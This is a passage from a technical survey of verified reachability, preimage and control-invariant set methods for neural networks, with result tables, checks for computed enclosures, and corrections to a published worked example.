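The choice of split matters when there are thousands of inputs. The gap U(x) - L(x) is a sum with one term per neuron. Halving a neuron's interval removes about three quarters of its term. Halving the interval of one of d inputs affects every neuron, but each by only about 1/d. The algorithm picks whichever split is expected to reduce the gap more, so it tends to split inputs when there are few of them and neurons when there are many inputs. It can also restrict several neurons at once to the narrow ranges where nearly all their sampled values lie. For p neurons, this gives at most 2p + 1 new patterns, whereas splitting each neuron's interval into three parts would give 3^p.

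Albool and Shoukry tested image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. The inputs were 784 pixel values for MNIST digits and 3,072 for GTSRB traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. Each domain was a small box around a test image. An input met the target if the correct class led by more than its median lead in the box, so about half the box belonged to the true set. The table shows results for two groups of networks with four layers of 500 neurons, where each pixel could change by 8/255. The last column is a rough calculation from the two shares before it.

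| Data and group | Share of true set in inner set | True set as share of outer set | Time | Part of box decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 48% | 63% | 73 s | 44% |
| GTSRB, 1 | 37% | 64% | 137 s | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 48% | 68% | 137 s | 50% |
| MNIST, 2 | 14% | 55% | 63 s | 16% |
| GTSRB, 2 | 6% | 54% | 126 s | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 2% | 51% | 88 s | 2% |

The results depend heavily on the network and are much better for smaller ones. For the last network, the outer set is almost the entire box and the inner set is almost empty. With pixel changes of 0.02, the first MNIST network, which has two layers of 100 neurons, had 85% in both columns after 6 seconds. A baseline that splits only the inputs had an empty inner set in all 108 runs, and its outer set was the whole box in 105 of them. It made a median of 4,095 splits, against about 400 for BernBRS. Albool and Shoukry adapted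 this baseline themselves because PREMAP does not support Bernstein activations.

These shares measure volume, estimated from random points in the box. Every input in the inner set is certified, but a large inner set can still leave out the inputs that matter most for security, because inputs chosen by an attacker may take up almost no volume in 3,072 dimensions.

Two further tests use networks that stand in for another system. In the first, a Bernstein network controls HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. Albool and Shoukry linearized the simulator along recorded runs that ended in a fall, then computed which states up to 20 steps earlier lead to the fall. The certificates hold only for the linearized model, not for the simulator.

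In the second test, they trained a Bernstein network to imitate the last part of TinyBERT, a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. One word in each sentence, represented by 312 numbers, could vary. They tried 6,321 replacement words across 43 sentences and proved that the Bernstein network keeps its label for 6,320 of them. TinyBERT kept its label for all 6,321, but they only tested this and did not prove it. A constant label is not always desirable. In "jones does offer a brutal form of charisma", replacing "brutal" with "ruthless" provably keeps the label positive. That seems right, but the proof would be just as valid for a word that should change the label.

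### Keeping a learned system safe forever

Preimages and backward reachable sets of this kind contain no choice of control. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, add one. A ReLU network f predicts the next state from the current state x and the control u. They look for a control-invariant set C, in which every state has a control that keeps the next state in C:

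∀x ∈ C ∃u, f(x, u) ∈ C.

A system that starts in C can stay there forever. The algorithm starts with a set of safe boxes and repeatedly removes those from which it cannot prove a return to the set. For each box, it first uses interval arithmetic to check whether any control could lead back. If so, a mixed-integer program looks for a single control that works for the whole box. Finding one proves ∃u ∀x within the box, which is stronger than necessary because different states can use different controls. The algorithm therefore splits boxes that fail and discards a box only when it reaches a minimum size. It stops when a round removes nothing.

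Li and colleagues applied this to keeping a car in its lane. The model has two state variables and a network with layers of 8 and 4 neurons. On a grid of 1,024 boxes, with steering limited to 5 degrees, the algorithm finished in about seven minutes, after 27 rounds and 5,478 solver calls. A grid twice as fine in each direction gave a larger set after 48 rounds. With steering of up to 20 degrees, the whole safe box was invariant.

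As with paving, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension. Six state variables at the same resolution would need about a billion boxes. The model has no disturbance. The guarantee covers only the network, which differs slightly from the car model it was trained to imitate.

### How many inputs the methods have handled

| Method | Quantified variables | Largest published cases |
|---|---|---|
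| Paving by Goubault and colleagues | Any prefix | 3 free variables, no neural network |
| Li and colleagues | One control per step | 2 state variables, 12 neurons |
| PREMAP | None | 240 pixels in the patch test above |
| Albool and Shoukry | None | 3,072 inputs, 2.3 million parameters |

No published test seems to apply paving with arbitrary quantifier prefixes to a neural network of any size. The largest example from Goubault and colleagues has three free variables, the position and heading of the vehicle in the earlier sections. They report a separate result for each coordinate, with 1.5%, 24% and 7.8% of the domain undecided.

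The methods that handle thousands of inputs answer a simpler question within small boxes around a given input. They gain most of their speed by splitting neurons instead of inputs, which paving would also need to do in order to scale. The logic of the inclusion tests does not rule this out. A test could use separate slope bounds for each sign of an undecided neuron, as long as it treats the resulting regions according to the quantifiers of the variables that determine the sign. However, if the sign depends on both a control and a disturbance, fixing it restricts both at once, and the rules for splitting one variable at a time do not cover this case.

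## Checking a computed enclosure

A wrong quantifier, derivative bound or sign can produce an incorrect enclosure that looks normal. A correct enclosure can also be uninformative, for example when the inner approximation is empty. Most of the checks below need only a few lines of arithmetic.

### Sampled estimates

For the prefix ∃x1 ∀x2 ∃x3, Goubault and Putot compare their results with the interval from

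min over x1 of max over x2 of min over x3 of f

to

max over x1 of min over x2 of max over x3 of f,

where each variable takes only sampled values. They note that this estimate is in general neither an inner nor an outer approximation. If the samples of an ∃-variable miss a useful choice, the estimate leaves out solutions. If the samples of a ∀-variable miss a harmful disturbance, it includes values that are not solutions.

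Both errors can occur at once. The function g from the section on one output has the exact set [6, 16.25]. It increases with x3, so sampling x3 at -1 and 1 is enough, and the result depends on the other two variables:

| Samples of x1 | Samples of x2 | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1, 0, 1 | -1, 1 | [6, 16.25] | None |
| -1, 1 | -1, 1 | [6.25, 16.25] | Too small |
| -1, 0, 1 | 0 | [5, 19.25] | Too large |
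| -1, 1 | -0.5, 1 | [6.25, 17.75] | Both |

The formula can fail even with exact minima and maxima, because it never checks whether any single x1 leaves a nonempty set. For the moving point with ∃x0 ∃u ∀w and no tolerance, the formula gives [-0.9, 0.9], although the true set is empty. To avoid this, one can intersect the ranges over the disturbance samples separately for each control sample, and drop any control sample whose intersection is empty.

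A sampled estimate that is too narrow also makes an inner approximation look better than it is. For the vehicle's x-coordinate, the exact interval [-0.1, 0.595] has width 0.695. Goubault and Putot report that their inner approximation is as wide as the sampled estimate and their outer approximation is 1.03 times as wide. These ratios are consistent with a sampled width of about 0.685. Relative to the exact width, they would be 0.99 and 1.01.

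If the prefix contains only ∃ and the function has a single continuous output, it takes every value between the smallest and largest sampled values, so that interval is an inner approximation, apart from rounding. If the prefix contains only ∀, one failing sample refutes an "inside" label. With alternating quantifiers, a counterexample must give values for the ∀ variables that make the condition fail whatever values the ∃ variables take, and each ∀ value may depend on the ∃ values that come before it in the prefix.

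### Reading an empty inner approximation

The outer approximation is the first thing to check. If it is empty too, so is the true set, as for the moving point with a space tolerance of 0.1. To find what to change, one can work through the prefix from right to left and note the ∀ at which the interval becomes empty. The variables after that ∀ are too weak to cancel the disturbance.

The true set can have zero volume even when the outer approximation is not empty. For example, f = (x1² - 1)x2 + x1 with the prefix ∃x1 ∀x2 has the true set {-1, 1}, but the slope bounds give the outer approximation [-1, 1] and an empty inner one. Splitting the range of x1 does not help, because the disturbance x2 has no effect only when x1 is exactly -1 or 1. Goubault and colleagues suggest combining their paving with methods that relax the constraints. With a space tolerance of d = 0.1, the set grows to [-1.1,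 -0.9] and [0.9, 1.1], and fixing x1 at -1 and 1 proves that every point in both intervals is robustly reachable within that tolerance.

A tolerance changes the question, however, and can turn an empty set into a nonempty one. Reducing d step by step helps to tell the cases apart, as long as the bounds remain tight:

- If the true set is empty, the solutions disappear while d is still positive. For the moving point, this happens just below d = 0.2.
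- If the true set is nonempty but has zero volume, solutions remain for every positive d, but their volume shrinks to zero. In the example, their total length is 4d.
- If the true set has positive volume, the volume of the solutions stays above a fixed positive value.

When a zero-volume set consists of isolated points, an existence test can replace the tolerance. To show that x² = 2 has a solution in [1.4, 1.5], the interval Newton method starts from the midpoint 1.45 and computes

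1.45 - (1.45² - 2)/[2.8, 3.0] ⊆ [1.413, 1.416],

where [2.8, 3.0] contains the slope 2x. The result lies inside [1.4, 1.5], which proves that this interval contains exactly one solution. Chenouard and Granvilliers (2026), in *RealPaver 1.1*, describe a solver that includes this method and can prove that solutions exist or that there are none. Its modelling language has no ∀, so it can only help once the universally quantified variables are gone.

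The remaining explanation is that the bounds are too loose. Splitting may then produce a nonempty inner approximation, as it did for the robot arm once the combined method divided the time interval. Other options are to fix the controls at a few good values, move the reference point or use the first-order methods in *Inner and outer approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*. If the inner approximation is still empty, whether the robust set is empty remains unknown.

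### The share of undecided volume

For pavings, Goubault and colleagues report the undecided boxes as a share of the search domain, so the figure depends on how large a domain one chooses. For the cubic example without splitting p, the share levels off at 6.0% of a domain of width 5, or a length of 0.30. But the solution set is only 0.93 long, and the inner approximation covers about 84% of it. In a domain ten times as wide, the same enclosure would have an undecided share of 0.6%.

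The ratio of the inner volume to the outer volume does not depend on the domain. Goubault and colleagues also paved each of the vehicle's coordinates separately, with larger starting ranges and a time limit of 2. The exact sets for their approximate model are easy to find by hand:

| Coordinate | Inner approximation | Exact | Outer approximation | Undecided share | Inner/outer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
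| x | [-0.96, 2.96] | [-1, 2.98] | [-1.01, 3.01] | 1.5% | 98% |
| y | [-0.99, 0.99] | [-1.46, 1.46] | [-1.94, 1.94] | 24% | 51% |
| θ | [-0.19, 0.19] | [-0.22, 0.22] | [-0.23, 0.23] | 7.8% | 83% |

Another useful check is how the share changes with the precision. For the cubic without splitting, it was 7.0%, 6.1% and 6.0% at precisions of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. The part above 6.0% shrinks about tenfold each time, as expected for small boxes along a boundary, while the rest comes from the inclusion tests. The precision can also be the limiting factor. With the combined method and a precision of 0.1 for x, the share stayed at 12.5% however finely the algorithm split p.

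A low share says nothing about whether the labels are correct, and a faulty test that labels too many boxes even lowers it.

### Rounding

Goubault and Putot point out in their slides that rounding the bounds on the central trajectory and the derivatives outward is safe for both the inner and outer approximations. But the endpoints of the inner approximation itself must be rounded inward, even when shortened for a table. For the vehicle, rounding the computed upper endpoint of 0.589999982 to three decimals gives 0.590, which is slightly above the proven bound but still inside the true set, which extends to 0.595.

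The ranges of the variables need similar care, because a computer cannot store some endpoints, such as 0.1, exactly in binary. An inner approximation remains valid if the stored range is slightly too large for a ∀-variable or slightly too small for an ∃-variable. An outer approximation remains valid if the errors are in the opposite directions.

Rounding matters most when a requirement holds with no margin. If the moving point's tolerance is exactly 0.2, the wind uses up all of it, so a tiny rounding error makes the inner approximation empty. Rerunning the computation with 0.2001 shows whether rounding caused the empty result.

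### What a solver can confirm

No program can decide every quantified formula over the real numbers if formulas may contain the sine function, even when ∃ is the only quantifier. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) shows that an algorithm exists for any quantifier prefix with bounded variables if a small error margin δ is allowed. The algorithm returns either "the formula is true" or "a slightly stronger formula is false", where the stronger formula requires, for example, f > δ instead of f > 0. If both answers are correct, it may return either.

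Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, built a solver of this kind on top of dReal, for formulas with the prefix ∃∀. It has two possible answers:

- "unsat" means that the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat" means that a weakened formula has one, with f ≥ -δ in place of f ≥ 0.

The solver relaxes an equation f = 0 to |f| ≤ δ, so "δ-sat" means only that the equation holds to within δ. If we ask whether the moving point can reach some z exactly under every wind, a solver with δ = 0.1 must return "unsat". With δ = 0.25, it may return either "unsat" or "δ-sat".

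For a requirement of the form ∃u ∀w, "unsat" can therefore confirm an "outside" label. To confirm an "inside" label, we can shrink the goal set by δ before running the check. Suppose the moving point must end in [0.8, 1.3] and we want to check the starting positions [0.02, 0.08]. With δ = 0.01, we check whether a single control brings the point from all of these positions into [0.81, 1.29] under every wind. An answer of "δ-sat" then proves the requirement for the original goal. Without the shrinking, "δ-sat" would prove the requirement only for [0.79, 1.31].

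The solver rules out values of the ∃-variables by searching for counterexamples among the ∀-variables, and this search is also approximate. A spurious counterexample that only nearly violates the condition does not rule out any values, so the solver could return "δ-sat" for an arbitrary small box. Kong and colleagues therefore require a violation of at least ε and search with a smaller error δ′, where δ′ < ε < δ. Every counterexample found is then real, and if the search finds none, the condition holds to within ε.

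Two of their examples show why margins matter. In both, the goal is to find a Lyapunov function, a positive function of the state that decreases along every trajectory and thus proves stability. For a pendulum, the formula requires the function's value to be above 0.5 and its rate of change to be below -0.5. With δ = 0.05, a "δ-sat" answer still guarantees that the value is positive and the rate of change is negative. But the solver also relaxes the bounds on the states where these conditions must hold, so the answer covers only 0.06 < x1² + x2² < 0.95 instead of the 0.01 < x1² + x2² < 1 in the query.

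For the other system, whose stiffness varies as 2 + sin t, the formula only requires the function's value to be above 0 and its rate of change to be below 0, so "δ-sat" does not prove either sign. A hand calculation shows that the function found decreases for all t in [0.1, 1], the range in the query. Outside that range, when sin t = 1, the function increases at the state (0.4, -0.76), so it does not prove stability for all times.

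### Recomputing the backward vehicle problem

Goubault and colleagues look for all x0 in [-0.1, 0.1] from which the vehicle can reach an x-coordinate in [0.49, 1] by time 0.5, whatever the disturbance b. The earlier hand calculation for the worst disturbance gave the solution set [-0.005, 0.1]. Their "outside" label for [-0.1, 0] is therefore wrong, because [-0.005, 0] belongs to the solution set.

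To find the mistake, we recompute the outside test term by term. At the reference time 0, the turning rate, the heading and y0 have no effect on x, which leaves four terms:

| Variable | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| ∃x0 | [-0.1, 0] | [-0.1, 0] |
| ∀b | [-0.005, 0.005] | 0 |
| ∃t | [0.495, 0] | [0, 0.505] |
| ∃z, subtracted | [0.49, 1] | [-1, -0.49] |
| Sum | [0.88, 1.005] | [-1.1, 0.015] |

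The printed terms for b and t are those for the negated prefix, where b has an ∃ and t has a ∀, and the goal interval has the wrong sign. The corrected test is inconclusive for the box [-0.1, 0], but for the smaller box [-0.1, -0.02] the sum is [-1.1, -0.005], which proves that the smaller box is outside.

The inside test for [0.05, 0.1] also contains an error. Its printed terms leave out the contribution of t, and the sum should be [-0.895, 0.05], not [-0.895, 0.005]. Both intervals contain 0, so the conclusion holds. These are arithmetic errors in a worked example, and the theorems behind the tests are sound.

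### A short checklist

1. Work out one extreme case by hand, and test a point from each "inside" and "outside" region near the boundary.
2. Check the quantifier and sign of every term, including the subtracted goal value z.
3. Make sure that the inner approximation lies inside the outer one.
4. If the inner approximation is empty, look at the outer one, then add a tolerance and reduce it, then tighten the bounds.
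5. Give the ratio of inner to outer volume along with the undecided share, and repeat the computation at a finer precision.
6. Round inner endpoints inward and outer endpoints outward.
7. Before using "δ-sat" as a proof, tighten every condition by δ, including those that define the domain.
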